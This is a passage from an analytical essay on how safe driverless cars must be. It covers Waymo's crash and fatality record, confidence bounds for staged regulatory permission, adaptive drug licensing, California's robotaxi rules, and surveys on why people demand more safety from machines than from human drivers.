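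Reviews of this kind also depend on descriptions that the company wrote. Jang used a language model to classify which vehicle had struck the other, based on companies' accounts. In 26 crashes, separate data on the point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The model classified only 7 of these correctly, because it tended to follow the company's framing. A human reader might do better, but the result is a reason to prefer counts of all crashes over judgements about fault.

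### What can be said about deaths

Through August 2026, three people's deaths had involved a driverless Waymo:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when it became part of a collision between several vehicles. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* says that Waymo was not at fault.
- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a Waymo was slowing to turn off the road when a motorcycle hit it from behind. Another car then hit the rider.
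- In Dallas in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo reported that its car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour when it touched him.

Reyes, a Texas injury lawyer, points out that early accounts are not final findings. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of the three deaths.

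Only the first two fatal crashes happened within the 271.3 million miles. Waymo had driven nearly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but it did not pass because the test allows no deaths. Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would have needed 12.5 years to drive that far. Waymo was driving almost 17 million miles a month in early 2026 and would have passed 275 million around the first week of July. That distance is practical for a commercial service, though not for testing before a service opens.

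What those two crashes show depends on the benchmark. At Kalra and Paddock's national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. A fleet no safer than people would have had two or fewer 43% of the time, so the record would prove nothing. But that rate counts people killed instead of vehicles involved, and it includes freeways. Scanlon and colleagues' 2021 figures count passenger vehicles in fatal crashes on the surface streets of the cities where Waymo drives most:

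| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human fatal-crash rate per billion miles | Expected fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 25.0 | 2.3 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33.2 | 2.7 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| Austin and Atlanta | 29.7 | 27 (assumed average) | 0.8 |
| Total | 271.3 | | 7.3 |

Two fatal crashes are 73% fewer than the expected 7.3. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer only about 2% of the time, which seems to pass a test at 95% confidence. However, 2021 was an unusually deadly year, and American deaths per mile had fallen by about a fifth by 2025. If Waymo's cities improved as much, the expected number drops to 5.9 and the chance rises to 7%. The San Francisco rate may also be too high for the suburban part of Waymo's Bay Area mileage. On the other hand, Waymo drives in the busier parts of cities, where people crash more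 often. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The record so far suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, and makes it unlikely that they are involved in more, but it cannot show how many fewer. Even with the favourable 2021 benchmark, the upper confidence bound is only 14% below the human rate. The human figure of 7.3 is not comparable with the zero deaths that Waymo's supporters could say its cars have caused, because many of the human drivers in fatal crashes were not at fault either.

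The far stronger result for serious injuries makes a large reduction in deaths plausible, since most of what prevents serious injuries also prevents deaths. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. However, a company's simulation of its own product is weaker evidence than data from real driving, and this one could not reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a computer would cause.

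### Why Waymo does not call this "safe enough"

Waymo judges what level of safety is reasonable before it releases each version of its software, using a set of tests and approval guidelines that it calls its Safety Framework. Engineers list the hazards, set acceptance criteria and check each candidate version against those criteria. The checks cover the vehicle's equipment, how the software drives, and how the company operates the fleet. Waymo says its crash comparison is not meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable.

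A *safety case* then presents the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for public roads with no human driver. In its safety case, Waymo describes the system, explains how it tests the system and which measurements it uses, and reports the results. The goal is absence of unreasonable risk, and beating the average driver does not by itself meet it. According to Waymo, the safety case also provides an independent check on whether the approval process is appropriate. The crash record later provides a test of whether the process worked.

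The distinction matters because a car can break important rules without hitting anyone, and crash rates do not include those violations. On 9 November 2026 the federal regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations of school-bus safety rules, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

The crash record is also a poor guide to the newest software, because Waymo combines the miles driven by every version. At its overall rate and its mileage in early 2026, Waymo would expect a serious crash about once every five months. If an update made the cars five times as dangerous, they would have about one a month, with a 39% chance of none in the first month. An update that made them as dangerous as human drivers would cause three to four a month, which the company would probably notice quickly. To catch a smaller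 decline in safety before it hurts people, Waymo has to rely on its pre-release tests, which use criteria it sets itself.

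## Can permission be given in stages while evidence builds up?

Driverless cars must drive at least 275 million miles before deaths alone can show that they are as safe as human drivers, and no company can drive that far without permission to run a large fleet. If the regulator requires this evidence before giving permission, the company can't collect it. Staged permission avoids this problem. The regulator lets a few cars drive, watches what happens and lets more cars drive if the record is good. Developers can widen an AI agent's powers in the same way.

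### Setting the size of each step

At each stage, the regulator allows a limited number of miles, and the company drives them and reports what went wrong. The regulator then recalculates the upper confidence bound on the death rate and widens, keeps or withdraws the permission depending on the result.

After n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n. If the fleet drives m more miles, the expected number of deaths at that bound is:

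(3 ÷ n) × m

When m equals n, the answer is always 3. After 1 million miles without a death, a fleet could still be 275 times as dangerous as human drivers, but even that rate would mean only three deaths over another million miles. After 275 million miles without a death, the upper bound on the fleet's death rate has fallen to the human rate, and at that rate another 275 million miles would again mean three deaths.

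A regulator can also work backwards from the harm it will tolerate. If it accepts D expected deaths per step at the bound, the next step can be:

m = D × n ÷ 3

The table shows what different choices of D mean for a fleet that has already driven 1 million miles. The last column assumes the regulator stops the fleet at the end of the first step in which anyone dies.

| Deaths tolerated per step (D) | Miles added at each step | Steps to reach 275 million miles | Expected deaths before the regulator stops the fleet |
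| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 27 | 900% | 3 | up to about 4 |
| 3 | 100% | 9 | up to 1.4 |
| 1 | 33% | 20 | up to 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 10% | 59 | up to 1.05 |

The limits in the last column hold however dangerous the cars are, because a more dangerous fleet kills someone sooner, while it is still small. Very short steps bring the limit close to one death but no lower, because the fleet stops only after someone dies. Without stages, if a regulator let cars ten times as dangerous as human drivers cover a billion miles before its first review, they would kill about 109 people.

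Stopping at the first death is too strict, however, because even a very safe fleet may not reach 275 million miles without one. The regulator can shorten the next step instead. One death raises the bound from 3/n to 4.74/n, so if D is 3, a fleet with one death in 100 million miles may drive another 63 million miles instead of another 100 million. But a death within the first 4.7 million miles is a good reason to withdraw permission, because human drivers would have only a 5% chance of killing anyone in that distance.

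D could come from an existing limit on risk. HSE's broadly acceptable risk of death, 1 in a million per year, means up to one death a year in a city of a million people. But if D is 1 and each step lasts a year, the fleet would take 20 years to get from 1 million miles to 275 million. Progress is this slow because the calculation leaves out everything engineers learned about the car before it drove.

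### Confidence from past operation

Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but without it the results are just as discouraging. Littlewood and Strigini consider an observer who starts out treating every failure rate as equally plausible, which they admit is rather unrealistic. After a failure-free run of length t, this observer gives the system a t ÷ (t + s) chance of surviving a further time s, so it has only an even chance of repeating the run. To have a 95% chance of passing without a death, each stage can add only about 5% to the miles already driven. After 1 million miles without a death, the chance of reaching 275 million without one is 1 in 275, however the regulator divides up the distance.

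Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, ask the assessor for one number, the probability that the system has no dangerous fault. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the safety of the next step that is consistent with that number and with safe operation so far. The table gives the starting probability an assessor needs.

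| Length of next step, compared with the record so far | For 90% confidence of no accident | For 95% | For 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-fifth | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

An assessor who starts out 82% sure that the system has no dangerous fault can therefore be 95% sure that it will repeat its clean record. If it has a fault that causes frequent accidents, one would probably have happened already. If the fault is very rare, it will probably not cause an accident in the next step either. The worst case is a fault in between, with a roughly even chance of having stayed hidden so far. If the next step is 100 times as long as the record, nearly all the confidence has to come from evidence from before the record began.

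A growing fleet uses up its permitted miles faster. Suppose the record justifies driving five times as many miles as the fleet has already driven. After a year without accidents, a fleet of constant size can run for five more years, but one that has grown steadily from zero and keeps growing at that rate can run for only about 17 months. Bishop and colleagues call this period the *confidence horizon*. In one of their examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the horizon to 10 months. If it adds only three a month for the first year, the horizon never falls below about 15 months once production starts.

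The method requires the vehicle and its surroundings to stay the same, and a single accident destroys the confidence it has built up. Bishop and colleagues therefore think it suits machines such as self-driving trucks in a mine, which might never have an accident. For ordinary cars, they recommend it only for early testing. An assessor who is 80% sure that a car is about as safe as a human driver, and wants to be 90% confident that there will be no accident, could allow one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If nothing goes wrong, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. Even a safe car will crash if it is driven far enough, and the method cannot yet handle that.

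Even a short trial can be informative if the main danger is a badly flawed design. Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of newly certified airliner models crash at most once in 10 million flights, but that 10% crash once in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the model is one of the bad ones. After 1,000 flights without a crash, that chance has almost vanished and the risk is about 1 in 7 million. But a model that crashes on average once in 10,000 flights would probably complete the same trial without a crash.

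The starting probability can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as systems whose safety assessments failed badly. A regulator can guard against this by choosing a low starting probability, but the steps will then be shorter.

### Staged approval of drugs

Drug companies already test in stages, giving a new drug to small groups of patients before larger ones. But the licence has traditionally been a single decision, which The Medicine Maker's *Adapting to the Future of Licensing* calls the "magic moment". Thousands of patients can then take the drug, including people the trials often excluded, such as those over 60 or with other illnesses. Some problems appear only after licensing. Between 2002 and 2011, 19 products lost their EU authorisation, according to Pharmaceutical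 Executive.

*Adaptive licensing* (2012) proposes replacing the single decision with repeated rounds of data gathering and review. A regulator might license a drug early for a small group of patients who badly need it, then widen or withdraw the licence as results come in. The European Medicines Agency piloted this approach and rejected many of the drugs that companies submitted for the pilot. *From adaptive licensing to adaptive pathways* (Eichler, Baird and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges that some people doubt the approach is feasible.

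Critics also object that about half of the drugs that pass mid-stage (phase 2) trials fail in large final (phase 3) trials (Proto 2017). If regulators licensed drugs after phase 2, half of them might be ineffective or unsafe. A patient with a fatal disease and no other treatment might reasonably accept those odds, but someone who has a good treatment should not. Early licensing therefore makes most sense when it is limited to patients with few alternatives. Robotaxi regulators cannot copy this restriction, because pedestrians near the cars do not choose to take part.

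### California's robotaxi permits

California requires a robotaxi company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. In early 2025, 31 companies had permits to test with a driver, six to test without one and three to operate commercially, according to Movemnt's *Autonomous vehicles logged 4 million test miles on California roads in 2024*. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026 require a company to drive 50,000 miles in each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and to prepare a safety case, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

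California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) says the DMV based the 50,000-mile minimum on test data from companies it had already approved. That distance provides almost no evidence about deaths, because a car that drives 50,000 miles without killing anyone could still have a death rate about 5,500 times the human rate. Even reported crashes are too rare to help, since human drivers would have about 0.1 of them over that distance.

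Miles with a safety driver are also hard to interpret, because the driver prevents some of the crashes the test is supposed to reveal. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the driver's intervention, but Salako and Muhammad warn that the answer depends on the simulation. California's DMV used to make companies report every time the automated system switched off during a test. It dropped that requirement because the reports included many routine or precautionary interventions and, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, gave no meaningful insight into safety. Companies now report system failures, hard braking and miles travelled.

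The DMV says it never relies on the minimum mileage alone and judges each application as a whole. The 50,000 miles mostly show that a company can run its cars at all. California's early stages therefore depend mainly on the safety case and the DMV's judgement of it, much as Bishop and colleagues' method depends on the starting probability.

The minimum is also the same whether a company plans to run 50 cars or 5,000. Staged permission matters most when a fleet grows, because most of the danger from a flawed car comes then. The new rules let the DMV limit a fleet's size, area and speed, or the weather it drives in, when public safety requires it. The DMV could use this power to make each expansion depend on the record so far. Such a rule would make little difference to Waymo now, because it has had two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Even at the upper bound of the crash rate estimated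 from that record, another month of 17 million miles would bring about 0.4 fatal crashes.

### Objections to learning in stages

The people around the first cars bear the risk of the experiment, while later passengers get most of the benefit. In Strigini's airliner example, the first 1,000 flights carry a 10% chance of a crash, and those flights make everyone who flies afterwards much safer. The first passengers could have refused to fly, but a pedestrian cannot avoid a test car. This is a good reason to start on slow streets and to compensate anyone who is hurt, but a weaker reason to reject stages. If a regulator is going to permit the cars at all, releasing them everywhere at once would put far more bystanders at risk.

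Software updates are a more serious problem. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles. If only the current version's miles counted, a company that drove 17 million miles a month and updated its software monthly could never bring the upper bound on its death rate below about 16 times the human rate. The old miles still count if the company can show that the update did not make the car less safe. However, Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large programs with a long history of repairs, another fix is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

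California's 2025 proposal required a company to drive another 25,000 miles with a safety driver before it could change its driverless testing permit in certain ways, such as adding a new area, changing its operating hours or setting a much higher top speed. The list did not include new software, although companies had to report which version they were using. A regulator could instead require companies to release each major software update in stages.

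It may also be hard to withdraw permission once people depend on a service. Residents who have sold their cars, or blind residents who take robotaxis to work, will resist losing the service. California suspended Cruise's permits, but few people relied on its cars at the time. Regulators can make withdrawal easier by announcing in advance what would trigger it, and by letting permits expire unless the company renews them, as California's testing permits do after two years. They can also stop a fleet from growing without taking it off the road. This is often the better choice, because removing cars that are disappointing but still safer than human drivers would increase deaths.

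Staged permission works worst against rare catastrophes. A power cut that strands 20 test cars is a nuisance. The same power cut could block a city's ambulances if it stranded 5,000 cars, and the small trial would give little warning of this. The limits in the first table also assume that each failure kills one person. If the regulator doubles the permitted miles at each step and stops at the first failure, it should expect up to 1.4 failures, however many people each one kills. If each failure is a faulty update that kills 2,000 people, the expected death toll is up to about 2,900. A regulator therefore has to limit the size of the worst failure separately, for example by capping how many cars can receive the same update at once.

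## Do people demand more safety from machines, and should rules follow them?

Staged permission works only if residents tolerate the cars at each stage, and in surveys most people say that a self-driving car should be much safer than a human driver. A rule requiring this would block some cars that would save lives. Whether regulators should adopt it depends partly on why people want the extra safety, because only some of their reasons are mistaken.

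### Where "four to five times as safe" comes from

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, concluded from a survey of 499 people in China that self-driving cars should be four to five times as safe as human drivers, or 75% to 80% safer. The researchers asked one group about roads with human drivers and another about a future in which self-driving cars did the daily driving. Each person read a list of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, and said how readily they would accept each one. The researchers inferred their figure from these answers by comparing the levels of risk that the same share of each group accepted. On average, that level was four to five times higher for human drivers than for self-driving cars.

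In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent put the same questions to 549 people in South Korea. For deaths, the average multiple was 5.5 in Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries, it was 4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries. The Chinese answers came from the 2019 survey, so only the Korean ones are a replication. Neither sample was representative, because interviewers recruited people in places such as parks, bus stations and shopping malls.

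The multiple describes a population as a whole and may not describe any individual in it. Suppose that acceptance falls by 20 percentage points each time the risk rises tenfold. Suppose also that, at some level of risk, half of people accept human drivers, but a quarter of that half would refuse self-driving cars however safe they were. Acceptance is then 12.5 points lower for self-driving cars, and the multiple is 10 to the power of 12.5/20, or about 4.2. A minority that rejects the cars outright can therefore produce the same multiple as a general demand for cars about four times as safe.

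Liu and colleagues also tested the multiple directly. They told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver and asked how acceptable its risks were. The average rating was 4.61 out of 10, almost the same as the 4.62 an earlier group gave a human taxi driver of average safety. But they didn't test any multiple between one and five, so people might have found a taxi two or three times as safe just as acceptable.

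The 2019 survey also found that half of the respondents wanted a much stricter standard, with the risk from self-driving cars at about a hundredth of the current risk on the roads. The researchers called this level broadly acceptable. The next table shows the follow-up's figures in deaths per million people per year.

| | South Korea | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk from self-driving cars that half of people accepted | 2.2 | 0.5 |
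| Risk from human drivers that half of people accepted | 10 | 2.1 |
| Actual risk on the roads | 85 | 188 |

The figures for self-driving cars are close to the 1 in a million that HSE considers broadly acceptable for industrial plants. But human drivers also fall short of the respondents' standard, so applying it literally would mean banning human driving. Human drivers would have to become about 8 times safer in Korea and 90 times safer in China before half of people accepted the risk.

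Starr's method would lead to the opposite conclusion, because it treats the risks that people already live with as risks they have accepted. Liu and colleagues answer that people put up with dangerous roads because they need to travel. That objection is fair, since driving to work doesn't imply approval of the death rate. But a "never accept" answer on a questionnaire is also weak evidence of what someone will tolerate if they continue to drive. Comparing the two groups is more informative than looking at either group's absolute limit, because whatever leads people to understate the risk they will tolerate probably affects both.

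Measured by injury crashes, Waymo may already be as safe as the respondents wanted. Human drivers would have had 5.6 times as many injury crashes over the same distance, or 3.8 times as many without the correction for unreported crashes. The multiple for deaths is much harder to confirm. To show from deaths alone that its cars are five times as safe as human drivers, a company would have to drive about 1.4 billion miles without a death. That would take almost seven years at Waymo's pace in early 2026, and showing that the cars are 100 times as safe would take about 135 years.

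### Why people ask more of a machine

People may demand more safety from machines because they overrate their own driving. Shariff and colleagues asked 1,745 Americans what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. Someone who believes this has a good reason to refuse a car that is 50% safer than average, because it would crash 47% more often than they think they do (0.50 ÷ 0.34 = 1.47). The people who rated themselves most highly tended to demand the safest cars.

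An answer of 66% could be correct. If nine drivers in ten have one crash each and the tenth has eleven, the average is two, so most drivers crash half as often as average. The researchers therefore asked 896 people in a second survey to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers. If the sample was representative, these answers cannot all be right, because only half of drivers can be safer than the median driver.

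The third study tested whether correcting this belief would change what people demanded. The researchers recruited 1,925 online workers and told half that people tend to overrate themselves, including as drivers. This lowered their average ranking of themselves from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st. This group then demanded less safety from a human taxi driver, but not detectably less from a self-driving taxi. Overconfidence therefore explains little of the extra safety people want from machines. It may not explain the pattern in the first two surveys either, because people answered both questions on similar scales from 0 to 100 and some may have preferred high numbers.

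The remaining gap is an example of *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject an algorithm even when it performs as well as a person or better. On average, people in the third study wanted a human taxi driver to be safer than 68% of drivers, but a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79%. A few people were more lenient toward the machine. In the second study, 19 respondents would have ridden in a self-driving car that drove worse than almost everybody, while only one would have accepted a human driver that bad.

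Algorithm aversion is a name for the gap and does not explain it. Loss of control can't be the main reason, although three-quarters of Americans want to be able to take over a self-driving car if something goes wrong, according to Batur and Pendyala, in *America meets the self-driving car*. Shariff and colleagues were comparing two taxis, and a passenger controls neither. Pedestrians don't control the cars around them either, yet in YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a survey of 1,112 American adults, 61% said that a car with an average human driver was safer to meet at a crosswalk, and 11% said that a driverless one was. The answers for passengers were similar. Some people may still be reassured by a driver they can talk to or make eye contact with.

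Distrust and fear seem to matter more, distrust for whether people accept the risks and fear for whether they would ride. Liu and colleagues told 292 Chinese students and 273 Korean students about a taxi that was exactly as safe as the average driver. Some read that a person drove it and others that it drove itself. In both countries, the students who read about the self-driving taxi trusted it less, feared it more and found its risks less acceptable. Lower trust accounted for about two-thirds of the gap in acceptance in China and two-fifths in Korea, while fear had no clear effect. But fear accounted for about four-fifths of the gap in Korean students' willingness to ride in the taxi. Some people may therefore tolerate self-driving cars on the road that they would be too frightened to ride in.

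The students gave all these ratings in the same questionnaire, so the analysis cannot show that distrust caused the lower acceptance. Their distrust is also hard to interpret, because the students were told that the self-driving taxi was as safe as the average driver, and those who distrusted it may not have believed that.

Research on blame has mixed results. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Liu, Du and Xu in which people judged a crash more severe and less acceptable when a self-driving car was involved. They also cite work by Awad, Levine and colleagues, who found that people blame the driver more when a human driver and an automated car both make mistakes. The two findings are compatible because Awad and colleagues studied cars in which a person and a machine share the driving, which gave people a human to blame. A robotaxi has no human driver, so the blame has to fall on the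 machine or its maker.

People also react strongly when something meant to protect them hurts them, which psychologists call *betrayal aversion*. Shariff and colleagues describe experiments by Koehler and Gershoff in which people awarded higher damages for a fire started by a smoke alarm than for one started by a refrigerator. People also preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. For every 10,000 people vaccinated, they accepted 100 more failures to avoid one case of harm, which is a lot even though a failed vaccine hurts only those who later catch the disease.

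Shariff and colleagues suspect that companies make this reaction worse by promising that their cars will prevent 90% or more of road deaths. The share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after fatal crashes involving Uber and Tesla vehicles. By 2025 it was back to about 60%, according to a survey by the motoring organisation AAA, reported in Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists*.

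### What people say and what they do

In YouGov's May 2026 survey, 65% of Americans said it was currently safer to ride with an average driver, and 7% chose a driverless car. If driverless cars became widespread, 34% expected more people to be killed or injured in traffic and 21% expected fewer. Waymo's record suggests the opposite, but YouGov asked about driverless cars in general, and outsiders cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's American competitors. "Not sure" was a reasonable answer to both questions, but only 15% chose it for the first and 29% for the second.

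A growing robotaxi industry has not made people much more trusting overall:

- The share of Americans who consider driverless cars the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in October 2025, according to UPI's report on a Gallup poll.
- American drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis between 2019 and 2025, Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues (2026), in *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025*, found.
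- J.D. Power's trust index stood at 39 out of 100 in 2026, the same as two years earlier, although the share of people who could correctly define full automation had risen from 43% to 58%, according to Tarantas News' *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*.
- AAA found a small improvement, from 9% of drivers who would trust a self-driving vehicle in 2024 to 13% in 2025.

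Americans are not unusual in this. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* found that Britons were the most uneasy about driverless cars, at 73%.

Waymo has had little trouble finding passengers. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that its cars completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, a record of about 357,000 a week. Compton (2026) reports in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service was by then open in 14 cities, and that tens of thousands of people had signed up for access in the three newest.

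These figures don't contradict the surveys. If each passenger took one ride a week, less than 1% of California's population could account for all 357,000 rides. In Los Angeles County, only 5% of the 1,280 residents surveyed in *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) had recently used a driverless taxi, and most doubted that the cars were safe. A robotaxi company can succeed with a small group of enthusiasts, but it needs permission from officials who also answer to everyone else. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that more Americans considered using Waymo in 2026 even as their impression of the company worsened.

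People who have ridden in driverless cars are much more comfortable with them. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults, 40% of those who had ridden in one said they would be very or extremely comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not (William Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*). Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults, using a looser definition of comfort, and found that 72% of those who had ridden in one were comfortable, compared with 21% of those who had not.

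The Pew survey's results are possible even if taking a ride changed no one's mind. Comfortable riders make up about 2% of all adults and comfortable non-riders about 5%. If that 7% had always felt comfortable and had been keener than other adults to book a ride, the survey would have produced the same results.

Comparisons between cities avoid some of this problem, because residents see the cars whether or not they ride in them. InsideEVs reported that people are more accepting of autonomous vehicles in cities where Waymo operates. In a Texas poll by an advocacy group, 36% of people in Austin considered the vehicles safe, against 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026). Even in Austin, then, most people did not call the cars safe. Waymo had been carrying passengers there for longer, but the cities differ in many other ways.

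Some people would reject self-driving taxis at any level of safety. CoMotion's *Robotaxis’ public opinion problem* describes a 2026 poll in which 53% of Americans said they would never ride in one, and 42% were still opposed even if assured that the taxis were 100% safe. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports that, in the same poll, 32% would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe. These people either object to something other than the risk or don't believe the guarantee. A stricter safety limit would do little to win them over in either case.

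### The case for following public opinion

A regulator might still want to respect the public's demands, partly because robotaxis expose people to risk without their consent. Someone who distrusts robotaxis can choose not to ride in one but cannot avoid meeting them in the street. Only 22% of people in Batur and Pendyala's survey felt comfortable walking or cycling near a self-driving car. In YouGov's survey, 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own town and 31% supported them.

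But pedestrians never individually agreed to the risk from human drivers either. Elected legislatures accepted that risk for them by licensing drivers, and they can do the same for robotaxis. This kind of consent supports a public decision about the cars, but it does not require everyone, or even most people in a survey, to be comfortable with them.

The democratic argument is better. Engineers can estimate how many people a car will kill, but they have no special authority to decide how many deaths are acceptable or who should bear the risk. Liu and colleagues call this a political matter. Three-quarters of Americans want communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in a self-driving car wanted this as much as those who had not. In YouGov's survey, 71% wanted more regulation.

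But people can want a say without wanting a particular limit. None of those questions was about how many deaths a delay would be worth. A survey about how safe a car must be encourages high answers if it doesn't mention what happens while people wait for the car, because high answers then seem to have no downside. A legislature that debated both sides of the choice would have a much better claim to represent the public than an average of survey responses.

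People also have good reason to doubt companies' figures, particularly after Cruise gave regulators a false report. Suppose a company says that its cars are 10% safer than human drivers. A resident thinks there is a one in four chance that the claim is badly wrong and the cars are really three times as dangerous. The risk that the resident should expect, as a multiple of the human rate, is:

(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 3) = 1.43

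The company would have to claim a risk one-third of the human rate to bring this figure down to 1. The resident would therefore demand a car three times as safe as a human driver, even without any prejudice against machines.

This is a sensible response to weak evidence, and it may explain some of the distrust that Liu and colleagues measured. But it is a reason to check the claims. If independent researchers cut the chance of a serious error from one in four to one in 20, the same resident should be satisfied with a car that is 11% safer. A permanent rule requiring cars to be four or five times as safe would keep penalizing companies after the evidence had resolved those doubts.

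The last reason is that even an irrational backlash leads to deaths. By the earlier calculation, a backlash that delays much safer cars by a few months can cancel ten years of benefits from slightly safer ones. A regulator who expects the public to overreact to crashes should therefore demand a larger safety margin than the risk alone would justify. Liu and colleagues make this argument against the 10% rule that Kalra and Groves studied.

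The right size for the extra margin depends on what people do after a crash, and surveys predict that poorly. Fear rose by 10 percentage points around the time of the 2018 crashes but later fell back. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise's crash, although most Americans had told pollsters for years that they were afraid of self-driving cars. A regulator would learn more from what happened to ridership, permits and legislation after past crashes than from asking people how safe the cars should be.

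### The case against

If regulators required self-driving cars to be four times as safe as people, they would have to reject a car that was only twice as safe. If that car could replace 10% of American driving without adding any trips, rejecting it would lead to about 1,800 more deaths a year, based on the 2025 death toll. The dead would include people who had wanted to ride in the car, as well as pedestrians and cyclists who had no say in the decision.

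By the earlier formula, an official who defended the rule by arguing that deaths caused by machines are worse would have to count each one as heavily as four or five deaths caused by human drivers.

Respecting people's preferences is also harder when a preference depends on a false belief. If a passenger picks a human taxi because she wants to arrive unharmed, but she is wrong about which taxi is safer, the state does not give her what she wants by removing the self-driving one. Shariff and colleagues want policies that people will accept, but they also say that "public attitudes are, of course, not public policy" and that policymakers should resist the public's more irrational biases. Liu and colleagues don't recommend their own multiple as a rule either. They warn that requiring it could deny the cars the driving experience they need to become that safe, and they suggest a middle ground.

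### Which demands would survive full information?

If everyone knew and believed the crash record, far fewer people would think an average driver safer than a Waymo, which would remove one large reason for demanding more of machines. But more facts about the dangers of human driving might not be enough. Rafe and Das (2026) analysed a 2024 national survey in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*. People who worried more about speeding, drunk and distracted drivers in their area had a slightly better opinion of AI's driving than other people with the same general attitude to AI. But they also tended to be less enthusiastic about AI in general, so overall their opinion of its driving was nearly the same as everyone else's.

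Some people could also still reasonably refuse to switch to a self-driving car. A sober, careful driver may really be much safer than average, and would be less safe in a car that is only 10% safer than average. That driver has a reason to keep driving, but no reason to stop a worse driver from switching. People who prefer a human driver can keep choosing one as long as human taxis are available. The surveys by Shariff and colleagues measured what people would choose for themselves, so regulators should be careful about using the answers to limit what everyone else can choose.

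A dislike of harm caused by machines could also persist when people know the risks. The people who chose the less effective vaccine had the relevant numbers in front of them. A free society can let someone accept a higher risk of death to avoid being killed by a computer. But a regulator who applied that preference to a whole city would be accepting the higher risk on behalf of residents who do not share the preference.

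People may also still fear driverless cars after being told they are safer. The young Koreans who read about a driverless taxi five times as safe as a human driver rated their fear and dread at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 3.5 for the human driver. In YouGov's survey, 62% of people said they would feel unsafe as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, compared with 26% in a city without them. Being frightened is unpleasant even when the danger is small, so the fear counts as a harm. But it would have to be very bad to outweigh the deaths and serious injuries that safer cars would prevent, and it may fade as people get used to the cars.

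Other worries are well founded. In the same survey, 59% listed technical malfunctions as a disadvantage of driverless taxis and 53% listed difficulty with unexpected situations. A fully informed person would still worry about a faulty update affecting thousands of cars at once, but a separate limit on shared faults would address that better than requiring the cars to be five times as safe on average.

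People would also still want someone held responsible for a crash. In YouGov's survey, 40% were concerned about confusion over liability. In the Texas poll, 80% to 83% wanted companies to be required to report every collision, and 72% to 79% supported mandatory fines. The group that commissioned the poll campaigns for stricter rules, but these demands are reasonable. A state can meet them without keeping safer cars off the road.

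Finally, many people worry about work. KPBS (2026) reported on a study of 2021 survey answers in which about 85% of 4,631 American adults expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Both fears could prove right, but neither is about crashes. A car that never hits anyone will not reassure a taxi driver who opposes robotaxis because they threaten her income. A city that wants to protect her can limit the number of robotaxis or help drivers find other work. A stricter safety rule would protect her job only while the cars failed to meet it.

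## Which standard do the rules for vehicles and medical AI use?

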